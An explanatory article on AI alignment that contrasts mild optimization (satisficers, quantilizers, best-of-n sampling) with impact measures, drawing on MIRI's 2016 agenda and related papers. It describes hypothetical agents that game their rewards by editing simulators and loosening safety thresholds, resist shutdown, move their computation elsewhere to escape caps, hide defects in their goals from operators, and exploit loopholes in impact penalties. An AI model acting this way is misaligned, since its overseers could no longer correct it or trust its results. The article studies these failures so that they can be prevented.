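# Limiting how hard an AI agent optimizes versus limiting how much it changes the world

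## What is the difference between limiting optimization and limiting impact?

Mild optimization and impact measures are two proposals in AI alignment for making an AI agent less dangerous when its goal is slightly wrong. Mild optimization, which some authors call soft optimization, limits how hard the agent tries, so that it pursues its goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. An impact measure is used to limit how much the agent changes the world. It is a number for how much the agent's actions change the world relative to some baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The two proposals are easy to confuse because the agent in the usual cautionary tale, which turns whole galaxies into paperclips, both tries too hard and changes too much.

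### Agents, proxies and Goodhart's law

An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about a result, and its objective is the rule by which it scores results. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) breaks such a program down into a set of available actions, a scoring function, a component that predicts how high each action would score, and a search that outputs an action with a high predicted score. If the search always returns the action with the highest expected score, the agent is a maximizer. This is the textbook ideal of a rational agent, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define as one that seeks the best expected outcome (quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2025). *Other-izing*, an entry in the early online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, points out that real machines fall short of this ideal because a computer with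 finite resources cannot work out the expected score of every possible action.

Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so the agent works from a proxy objective, a goal that only approximates what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains the code behind an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

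Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four forms of the law, including the regressional and the extremal. The regressional form is fairly mild. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get a team that is less skilled than its height suggests, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. In the extremal form, the search reaches options where the correlation no longer exists. An agent runs into this problem only when it leaves typical options behind. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes something similar in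 the training of today's language models. Early on, a high proxy score goes with genuine quality, but later the model learns to look good under evaluation.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and it does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reviews formal work which finds that the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the true goal compared with the gap between goal and proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how far developers optimize it, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to think that an agent limited in this way could still be useful. Under their assumptions, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what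 they want, while random behaviour is safe. But they also prove that, however little information the designers supply, there is some proxy and some low level of "optimization pressure" at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without that information. The proof shows that such a proxy and level exist but does not identify them.

One response to a bad proxy is to weaken the optimization. Another is to leave the optimizer as strong as it was but give it a reason to avoid changing the variables that its objective omits. The second starts from Russell's observation, quoted by Soares, that if the objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, an optimizer will often push the rest to extreme values.

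### Three agents and a pink car

The standard example for telling these responses apart also comes from Arbital, in the entry *Mild optimization*, now available on GreaterWrong. In it, a user asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink.

A maximizer keeps going after it has painted the car, because some further action nearly always raises its expected score a little. In the extreme case, it fills the galaxies with pink cars. A mild optimizer stops once the car is painted well enough, even if it could still raise its score slightly. A low-impact agent looks for a way to paint the car that changes as little else as possible. Arbital's *Low impact* gives pink nanomachines as an example of a method such an agent should reject. These are microscopic robots that keep copying themselves after they have covered the car. The copying is an unnecessary side effect, a change the agent causes that is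 not part of its task.

Arbital argues for penalizing change in general, rather than only bad change, because any list of the things an agent must not disturb would be long, would depend on human values at every point, and would miss whatever its writers failed to foresee. "Have fewer side effects" might be much simpler to specify or teach. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers usually penalize departures from a baseline in which the agent takes no action. It is still only a hope that this approach will prove simpler. If an agent paints a car pink, for example, the owner should be able to notice the color, but a crude measure of change counts the owner's noticing as impact too.

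Mild optimization restricts how an agent selects a plan, while an impact measure restricts what the selected plan does to the world. In the scheme Soares describes, mild optimization changes the search for a plan and can leave the scoring function as it was. Designers usually build an impact measure into the score, as a penalty that grows with the measured change, and leave the search unchanged. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar distinction in *New paper* (2016), which announced a research agenda that listed both problems, between limiting the resources a system puts into a decision and limiting how much change the system decides to cause.

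It follows that a low-impact agent may still be a maximizer. It searches as hard as ever, only now it also searches for ways to bring the impact number down. And a mild optimizer may have no representation of side effects whatever. All four combinations are possible:

| | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard optimization** | Turn all reachable matter into pink cars, since each one makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink. | Search for months for the paint job with the smallest measurable footprint, and choose one that also keeps passers-by from noticing the car. |
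| **Mild optimization** | Take the first idea that would work, which happens to be self-copying pink nanomachines, and look no further. | Buy a can of pink paint, paint the car, check it once and stop. |

The plan to keep passers-by from noticing is adapted from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), the agenda that MIRI was announcing. In that paper, an agent with an impact penalty uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it as it goes about its daily tasks. "Low impact" in the table therefore means low according to the impact measure. Arbital describes stranger plans of the same kind, such as a weather-control system that stops the agent's later actions from disturbing the weather. Most people would call that a very large impact. The nanomachine plan has the opposite mismatch, because a short, low-effort search produces an enormous result.

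*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) traces the case for weaker search to the intuition that an agent needs more optimization pressure to discover a way of gaming its reward than to discover the behaviour its designers wanted. The paper expresses doubt that the tradeoff is worthwhile, because weaker search makes the agent worse at all planning, including for the parts of a task that posed no risk. An impact penalty discourages large changes to the world, so it interferes little with tasks that a small change can accomplish and a great deal with tasks that are meant to change a lot, such as curing a disease.

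### Why a small goal does not stop a maximizer

A modest goal like "paint one car pink" may seem to make limits on optimization and impact unnecessary, because the goal already sounds limited. Suppose the designer scores the agent 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This goal is bounded, since a second pink car adds nothing to the score.

But the agent is never quite certain that it has succeeded. If a plan works with probability p, its expected score is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success therefore beats a plan with a 0.999 chance. A maximizer takes that gain of 0.0009 however much the plan damages the rest of the world, because the score doesn't count the damage. A plan with a 0.99999 chance then beats that one. More generally, according to the GreaterWrong entry, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe if for every prospect there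 is a better one that takes one more erg (a very small unit of energy).

Soares makes the same point with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill one cauldron. Even when it is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full, the broom keeps fetching water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. The agent in Taylor et al. has to make only 1,000 paperclips, but it uses all its resources to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors were working. In each case the designer has capped the score but not how far the agent will go to be certain of achieving it. A bounded goal changes what counts as success, but it doesn't change the selection rule or penalize side effects.

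A satisficer instead accepts any option whose expected score passes a set threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that Herbert Simon coined the word for behaviour that aims at an aspiration level rather than an optimum. With a threshold of 0.95, the ordinary paint job passes because it has a 0.999 chance of success, and the agent may stop there.

Commenters on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argued at length about how a satisficer differs from a maximizer with a bounded goal. Armstrong's satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, it has 0.9 × 10 = 9 and can stop, whereas a maximizer with a capped score would keep counting the ones it had. One commenter separated the two rules with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten,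 so the satisficer can accept it. For a maximizer whose score stops rising at nine paperclips, the gamble has an expected score of only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would much rather make nine. Satisficing is therefore different from maximizing a bounded score, though in this example it is hardly the more sensible rule.

Satisficing does not guarantee mildness either. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of a pink car also clears the 0.95 threshold, so the rule allows it. Taylor et al. imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that would pass. The rule also lets the agent do worse than it could. Arbital notes that if some policy scores 0.98, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could mix it with a small chance of a policy worth nothing; on those numbers the chance could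 be as high as about 3%. Armstrong adds that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer would clear the threshold too. The rule permits a mild plan, but whether the agent picks one depends on the order in which it finds its options and how it chooses among those that pass.

### What "how hard" measures

An agent can optimize hard in at least three senses. One is the amount of computation, in processor time and energy, that goes into a decision. Capping it is the most literal way to carry out MIRI's description of mild optimization. Early stopping, where engineers end a training run before the model fits its data too closely, is a crude version that Taylor et al. count as ad hoc mild optimization. Another is breadth of search, meaning how many candidate plans the agent examines and how far ahead it follows them. Game developers restrict this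 when they cut a chess program's search depth so that human players have a chance.

The remaining sense concerns how improbable the result is, regardless of the process that produced it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and taking the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction, which gives a score in bits. An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution instead of a simple count, so 2 bits means that the chance of doing at least this well by default was one in four. The pressure parameter of Marklund and colleagues is related,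 since their agent is penalized for shifting its choices away from a default set of policies.

Two actions can be equal in one of these senses and very different in the other. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best world the agent can conceive of and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but by Yudkowsky's measure pressing the first shows vastly more optimization. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests using "power" for the improbability of the result and "effort" for how much work the search takes, which seems a sensible convention. There is no agreed way to measure optimization as a whole. Taylor et al. said in 2016 that it was not yet clear how to do so, and the 2023 review found faults in each candidate measure it tried. One of them drops towards zero if someone adds a terrible outcome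 that has no chance of happening to the list of outcomes.

Which plans a cap on optimization blocks depends on what the designer means by "optimization". Suppose the agent already has the recipe for the pink nanomachines in memory. Using it takes almost no computation and no search, so a cap on either would allow the plan. A cap on improbability would probably block it, because hardly any ordinary way of painting a car involves self-copying machines, but it wouldn't limit how long the agent could think. The quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a list of ordinary actions, relies on this kind of cap, so its safety depends heavily on what counts as ordinary.

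## Why did early research agendas list them as two separate problems?

In May 2016, MIRI announced a research program on eight technical problems, with low-impact agents as item 6 and mild optimization as item 7. MIRI wanted to study how to make AI safe if techniques like the machine learning of the day proved enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can reason across as many domains as a human can. Half of its research team planned to spend most of their time on the program for at least a year.

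The separation was slightly older than the announcement. In March, Yudkowsky (2016) posted a list of problems titled *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. The version on GreaterWrong lists a "safe impact measure" and mild optimization separately and calls them related but distinct. It also defines mildness partly in terms of impact, saying that a mild agent should not try so hard that it looks for every loophole in a definition of low impact. This definition assumes that the impact measure will have loopholes.

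### An AI for limited tasks

MIRI's agenda focused on what it called task-directed AI. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "genie", an AI that carries out instructions, as distinct from a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk by MIRI's Jessica Taylor, gives the examples of building a million houses and curing cancer. Both are large jobs, but each has a point at which the work is done. An instruction to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of on reflection is too abstract to count as a task. Taylor hoped that task-directed AI would be enough to avert the most immediate global risks, after which people could build more ambitious systems under less time pressure. One of the agenda's assumptions was that building such an AI is a good idea. Taylor called the assumptions plausible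 but was not confident that all of them were true.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why this kind of system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The system can ask its user questions before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Explaining what counts as curing cancer safely is hard, but it may be easier than explaining everything people value. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that humans would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what people would tell it to do. A defender of task-directed AGI replied that a cautious, low-impact AI might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. On this view, the limit on impact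 makes up for much of what the AI doesn't know about human values, so a flaw in that limit would be serious.

Giving an AI a limited task does not limit how hard it optimizes or how much it changes the world. The GreaterWrong entry on tasks gives the example of a broom that can settle for a 95% chance of a full cauldron. The broom may still flood the workshop or destroy the world, because nothing yet forbids excess effort or excess impact.

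### The arguments for wanting both

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), which followed in July, distinguishes research on how to state the right goal (value specification) from research on how to prevent great harm when the stated goal is wrong (error tolerance). MIRI put both limits under error tolerance.

The two limits therefore address the same danger, and Taylor's talk presents them as alternative responses to it. A robot that has to put a sandwich in a room could slightly raise its chance of success by first making sure that nobody can switch it off. An impact penalty lowers the score of plans that interfere with people. Mild optimization lets the robot stop searching once it has the plan of simply making a sandwich. Either limit would be enough here if it worked perfectly, but people argue for having both because they expect that neither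 will.

One argument is that mildness can limit impacts that nobody managed to measure. Suppose an AI has to build a house for a homeless family. A good impact measure would discourage it from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, but would permit the large improvement its designers want in the family's life. Taylor and colleagues already knew that a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein failed this test. The proposal measures impact against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so the AI might get a lower impact score by building the house and then keeping the family out.

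Given such problems, MIRI presented item 7 as a precaution in case the criteria for item 6 were flawed or missed something important. Designers might put an absolute cap on the system's effort, or let it use only as much as it needs for a reasonably high chance of success. Because a cap on effort doesn't depend on a description of what the AI should leave alone, it can reduce damage to things that the impact measure omits.

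Mildness also makes a flawed impact measure less likely to break, because some flaws do no harm until a search finds them. Arbital explains that a penalty that rules out an AI's best plan pushes the AI toward a similar plan that happens not to count as impact. Alignment researchers call that plan the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a loophole and gets a perfect score. An agent that looks at ten random plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that looks at ten million will almost certainly find one and, if it is a maximizer, choose it.

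The goal in the GreaterWrong entry on mild optimization is therefore an agent that gets its impact fairly low and leaves it there, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place. The agent has to optimize mildly for low impact as well as for the task. An agent that settled for a good-enough paint job, but searched without limit for the lowest-impact way to do it, would put the impact measure under as much optimization pressure as before.

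Designers need to limit an agent's impact as well as its effort, because small efforts can have large effects. MIRI thought that large impacts are more likely to come from large efforts, since less capable systems tend to be less likely to have large unintended side effects, but it called the correspondence imperfect. There are exceptions in both directions. A chess program can examine millions of positions and then move one pawn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The paper uses the example to criticize a measure of influence that counts the button as a single bit, but it also shows that a huge impact can take very little effort. A cap on effort would not stop the agent from pressing the button.

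The remaining argument comes from computer security. According to GreaterWrong, designers should try to make each part of a system safe by itself, then design the rest to be safe even if that part has a flaw. Another GreaterWrong entry gives the example of a programmer who stores a password in plain text on a machine in a locked and guarded room, reasoning that nobody can get in to read it. A cryptographer would scramble the password anyway, in case there is a way in that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a designer with an apparently sound impact measure should still make the agent mild, in case the measure has a flaw that nobody has noticed. But the designer should fix known flaws in the measure rather than rely on mildness to compensate for them.

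A commenter on that entry objected that work on extra safeguards competes with other work. Some approaches to AI safety look unusable because they would make a system a hundred times as expensive to run, and the commenter wanted to solve problems like that first, then become more cautious once researchers had a better idea of which approaches could work. The security argument also doesn't establish how much a second safeguard adds. If an impact measure and a cap on effort each miss one dangerous plan in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent. A plan gets past both if it is easy to find and the impact measure overlooks it.

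MIRI also had a more practical reason to work on both. It wanted to pursue all eight problems at once in case some turned out to be unsolvable, and it hoped that ideas from one would help with another.

### Self-modification and outsourced computation

Item 8 on the list was averting instrumental incentives. An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something, such as acquire money and computers or avoid being switched off, because it helps with almost any goal. Mild optimization depends on this problem in a way that impact measures mostly do not.

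Taylor and colleagues suggest that engineers might make an agent mild by tuning its capabilities until it can achieve only good-enough results. This works only if the capabilities stay where the engineers set them. If the engineers cap the agent's processor time, for example, the agent could use a little of its allowance to write a program that does the hard searching on rented servers, or to rewrite its own code to remove the cap. The agent itself would have made little effort, but together with its program it would optimize as hard as a maximizer. A writer on GreaterWrong compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AGI because that is easier than doing the work. Taylor and colleagues conclude that mild optimization would be much simpler if the agent had no incentive to modify itself or move its computation elsewhere.

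An impact penalty is less prone to this problem. According to Arbital, there is no obvious difficulty when low impact is part of the agent's goal, apart from a puzzle about two agents that back each other up. This is probably because an agent that builds a helper has an incentive to give it the same goal, which includes the penalty. Mildness is part of how the agent searches, and the goal gives the agent no reason to make the helper mild too.

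The two problems are hard for different reasons, which is a good argument for listing them separately. Researchers who want to limit an agent's impact have to distinguish side effects from intended consequences. Those who want to limit how hard it optimizes have to measure optimization in a way that includes whatever the agent delegates.

MIRI listed item 8 separately because it may be possible to remove some incentives completely. An incentive to stay switched on, for example, can lead to both large efforts and large impacts. If the agent never had that incentive, the limits on optimization and impact would not have to counteract it. In 2016, researchers had no satisfactory way to remove such incentives. If they reward an agent for shutting down when people want it to, the agent gains by making people want to shut it down.

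### The agenda that left mild optimization out

Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley chose five problems they considered ready for experiments: side effects, reward hacking, overseeing an AI whose work takes a lot of time or effort to check, exploring safely while learning, and coping with situations unlike those in training. They illustrated all five with a robot that cleans an office.

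"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses side effects in a way that closely matches item 6 of MIRI's agenda, impact measures. In its example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. The proposed remedies include a penalty on change and a limited "budget" of impact. In July 2016, MIRI published a chart matching the two agendas, which paired impact measures with "avoiding negative side effects". The chart showed no counterpart for mild optimization or for several other items, including averting instrumental incentives.

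The closest match is in the discussion of reward hacking, which happens when an agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law as one cause, and they too connect it with strong optimization. For example, if designers reward a cleaning robot for using bleach because bleach use normally goes with clean offices, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. Most of their remedies change the reward or protect it from tampering, rather than weaken the optimization.

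One remedy for reward hacking is to cap the reward, which removes the incentive to pursue a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that a cap won't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Limiting the robot's effort might not stop it either, since closing its eyes is easy. Reward hacking therefore overlaps with excessive optimization but is not the same problem.

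The discussion of safe exploration contains another partial match for mild optimization. Designers can train an agent on human demonstrations and then limit how far it strays from what it learned there. This resembles a quantilizer's reliance on ordinary actions. But it is meant to prevent accidents while the agent is still learning what its actions do, whereas mild optimization is also meant for an agent that understands its options very well.

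Amodei and colleagues do not discuss why mild optimization is missing, but the way they sort problems may be part of the explanation. They ask whether the designer wrote the wrong objective, couldn't check the right one often enough, or had the right one but a system that learned badly. This scheme presupposes that the system maximizes something, so it does not include maximizing too hard as a separate fault.

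Their preference for problems that were ready for experiments probably mattered too. According to GreaterWrong, the main difficulty in mild optimization is stopping an agent from turning itself into a maximizer or building one, and this problem seemed hard to reproduce in the machine learning systems of the time. Still, Taylor and colleagues proposed an experiment on a simpler part of the problem, in which researchers would build games like the Atari classics with deliberate glitches and look for methods that score well without using them.

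### Graceful failure

Taylor and colleagues made only modest claims for the two limits together. They grouped them with "conservative concepts", which would keep an AI that makes screwdrivers from producing strange borderline cases, such as extremely tiny ones. They wrote that progress on these problems would make it easier to design advanced systems that "fail gracefully" and that people can test and modify during operation. An AI with all of these properties would be "much easier to safely use" than one that literally maximizes an objective. That is a low bar, and an AI could meet it without having the right goal. Other items on their list dealt with specifying goals and with human oversight.

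Graceful failure is valuable because it gives people time to find mistakes. If an agent with a slightly wrong goal makes a moderate change with moderate effort, its operators have a chance to notice and fix the goal, which they might not have with a maximizer. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that a capable agent has an incentive to hide defects in its goal, since operators who find a defect will change the goal and the agent will then be unlikely to achieve the old one. Whether operators can correct the goal therefore also depends on item 8, averting instrumental incentives.

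Taylor and colleagues also wanted solutions that would work for systems much more capable than those of 2016. Many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources and abilities to optimize harder, and the researchers expected this safeguard to become less reliable as AI improved.

The program made little progress at first. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) rated the year's progress on error tolerance as "limited", below the "modest" progress it had forecast, and described the investigations as still very preliminary. Error tolerance is a broader category than the two limits, and the review's examples are about getting an agent to accept correction. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) forecast that progress on error tolerance would again be limited, the lowest rating on its five-point scale, while the institute's researchers turned to newer questions.

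## How can an agent's optimization be limited, and what does the limit guarantee?

The best-understood way to limit an agent's optimization is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. Like a maximizer, a quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score on the proxy objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, which its designers assume to be fairly safe. The base distribution might, for example, weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm from such an agent, relative to the harm from the base distribution itself. Developers of language models now use related limits, most of which guarantee less.

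### How a quantilizer chooses

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, U(a) its expected score, and q a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The threshold M is the lowest score for which the actions scoring above it have a total base probability of at most q. Write P₊ for the total base probability of the actions above the threshold and P₌ for that of the actions exactly at it. The quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), where

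- Q(a) = D(a)/q if U(a) is above M,
- Q(a) = 0 if U(a) is below M,
- Q(a) = (D(a)/q) × (q − P₊)/P₌ if U(a) equals M.

The last rule handles ties, following the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). It divides the remaining probability among the actions at the threshold in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose the task is to paint a car pink and there are four ways to do it, listed here from the highest score to the lowest:

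| Method | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release self-copying pink nanomachines | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Hire a professional | 4.99% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Borrow a spray gun | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Use a brush | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The top two methods have a combined base probability of 5%. The quantilizer multiplies both probabilities by ten, so it chooses one of these methods half the time and the spray gun the other half. With q = 1, it would copy the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it ends up choosing the highest-scoring action with nonzero base probability, which here is the nanomachines.

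### Why expected cost rises at most 1/q-fold

The proof starts by showing that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An action above the threshold becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, and an action below it has probability zero. For an action at the threshold, Q(a) is D(a)/q multiplied by (q − P₊)/P₌. P₊ + P₌ must be at least q, because otherwise a lower threshold would have met the definition, so that fraction is at most 1 and Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.

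Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage an action does to the neighbours' property. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q and c(a) ≥ 0, each term in that sum is at most D(a) × c(a)/q. Adding up the terms gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody has written the cost function down or thought of it, which is the quantilizer's main attraction for designers who expect to overlook some costs.

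The bound is relative to the base distribution, though, and it applies to an average. If c(a) is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, its expected value is the probability of a catastrophe, so a 0.1-quantilizer can make a catastrophe ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In the car example, the quantilizer releases the nanomachines one time in a thousand. It is much safer than a maximizer, but nobody should switch it on, because the base distribution was already too dangerous.

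The bound on expected cost depends on the agent choosing at random. If the agent always takes one action a, it multiplies that action's probability by 1/D(a), where D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. A reader of the online explainer *explained simply quantilizers* suggested always taking the action at the 95th percentile. If that action has a base probability of one in a million, the expected cost could be a million times higher. Another reader suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the extreme end. That band also holds a tenth of the base distribution, so the same tenfold bound applies. But it lowers the agent's expected score, so it makes sense only if the designers have some reason to think the highest-scoring actions are the most harmful.

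### When quantilizing is the best available rule

Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score while keeping the same guarantee. The guarantee requires that expected cost rise by at most a factor of 1/q for every possible non-negative cost. This includes costs that fall entirely on a single action, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely. The highest-scoring rule under this cap gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

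The result assumes that the designers know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is acceptable. Designers who know more, such as which actions are likely to be harmful, may be able to do better. The result also applies to a single decision, and the factor can grow when an agent makes many decisions in a row.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Carey treats an action's true value as its explicit score U plus a hidden reward I that the designers left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the average hidden reward in those demonstrations is at least −k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in practice. The strategy with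 the best guarantee depends on how far the hidden reward can go in each direction, with c a positive number or, in the first row, possibly zero:

| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizing | The quantilizer's average score − k/q − (1/q − 1)c |
| At least −c | Maximizing or imitating, whichever has the higher guarantee | The highest score − c, or the demonstrators' average score − k |
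| No limit either way | Imitating | The demonstrators' average score − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's original setting, where an action can be worse than its score but never better. In the second row the damage is bounded, so there is less reason to choose a quantilizer over a maximizer. In the worst case, the actions that made the demonstrations look adequate are all below the quantilizer's threshold, so it never takes them, and every action it takes falls short by the full c. A maximizer has the same shortfall but a higher score, so it does better in this case.

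The third row shows why it matters to rule out hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of unmeasured good, and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. Imitating people then does no net harm on average. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions and averages −100. Expected harm, counted by itself, has risen from 50 to 100, the twofold increase that the bound allows, but the quantilizer no longer does the good that balanced the harm. MIRI acknowledged this weakness in its 2015 announcement, saying that quantilizers do badly in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

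When an AI's task is to paint a car, it seems reasonable to assume that the effects left out of the score are mostly harmful. That assumption is less reasonable for an AI whose ordinary decisions have large and unpredictable long-term effects. For such an AI, the safest of Carey's strategies is to imitate people and give up on doing better than them.

### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. For two of the tasks, the networks that learned from demonstrations had just two layers of 20 units.

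In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on a hill, and the true score falls by one point at every time step. The proxy rewards the car for being far to the right, so the reinforcement learning agent parks on the right-hand hill and never finishes. In Hopper, a simulated robot is supposed to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward, and the agent leans until it falls over. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary game score, which the agent raises by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever. The true score is the game score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped.

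Carey used 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The quantilizers, with values of q between 0.01 and 0.5, learned to copy only the demonstrations that scored best on the proxy, while an imitator learned to copy all of them.

The quantilizers got higher true scores than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks, but they compared less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, while quantilizers with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, although Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, because the hidden reward there was never positive.

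Carey points out that these quantilizers were approximations learned from samples of the base distribution. The top 1% of 380 games is about four, which is very little to learn from. Still, a method meant to improve on its demonstrators should beat a copy of them more often than one time in three.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

One critic argues that a q-quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in about log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic judged the quantilizer a failure too.

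The argument has to work in both directions. To show that the quantilizer does at least as well as the short-output optimizer, the critic uses a generic base distribution over all strategies, in which a strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. The best 10-bit strategy then has a probability of about 1/1,024, so when q is about 1/1,024 or a little less, every strategy in the top fraction q is at least as good as that one. To show the reverse, the critic imagines a pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one entry in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so one should appear within the first few thousand entries. The optimizer can select it by giving its position in the list, which takes a few more than 10 bits.

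With a safe base distribution, the first half of the argument fails. "Write a program that maximizes the score, and run it" is a short instruction, but suppose people would act on it only one time in a trillion. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 would then act on it at most about one time in a billion, whereas the short-output optimizer would do so every time if that scores best. The second half still holds for any base distribution that the optimizer can sample from. But in that case the optimizer uses its 10 bits to choose among ordinary actions, which is much less worrying than using them to choose any program it can describe.

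So the objection works against a quantilizer over generic strategies, but not against the kind Taylor proposed, whose base distribution is roughly human behaviour. It does show that randomizing over the top 0.1% of a distribution provides no safety by itself.

### Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty

Picking the best of several random samples is also a common way to use a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers to a question, a second network called a reward model scores each one by estimating how much people would like it, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

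Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability on a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n "almost as good" as a quantilizer. To build an actual quantilizer, the commenter would estimate the cutoff score for the top fraction q by sampling, then draw answers until one exceeds it.

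It takes about 1/q draws to get one acceptable answer this way, so a very small q takes a lot of computation. Training a model to quantilize directly would avoid the repeated sampling, but a contributor to a proposal for risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of the newsletter of the research group Forethought, said that how to do this is an open problem. The base distribution may also be unreliable. Another commenter on the explainer noted that language models learn from a lot of fiction, which can skew their predictions of what people would do.

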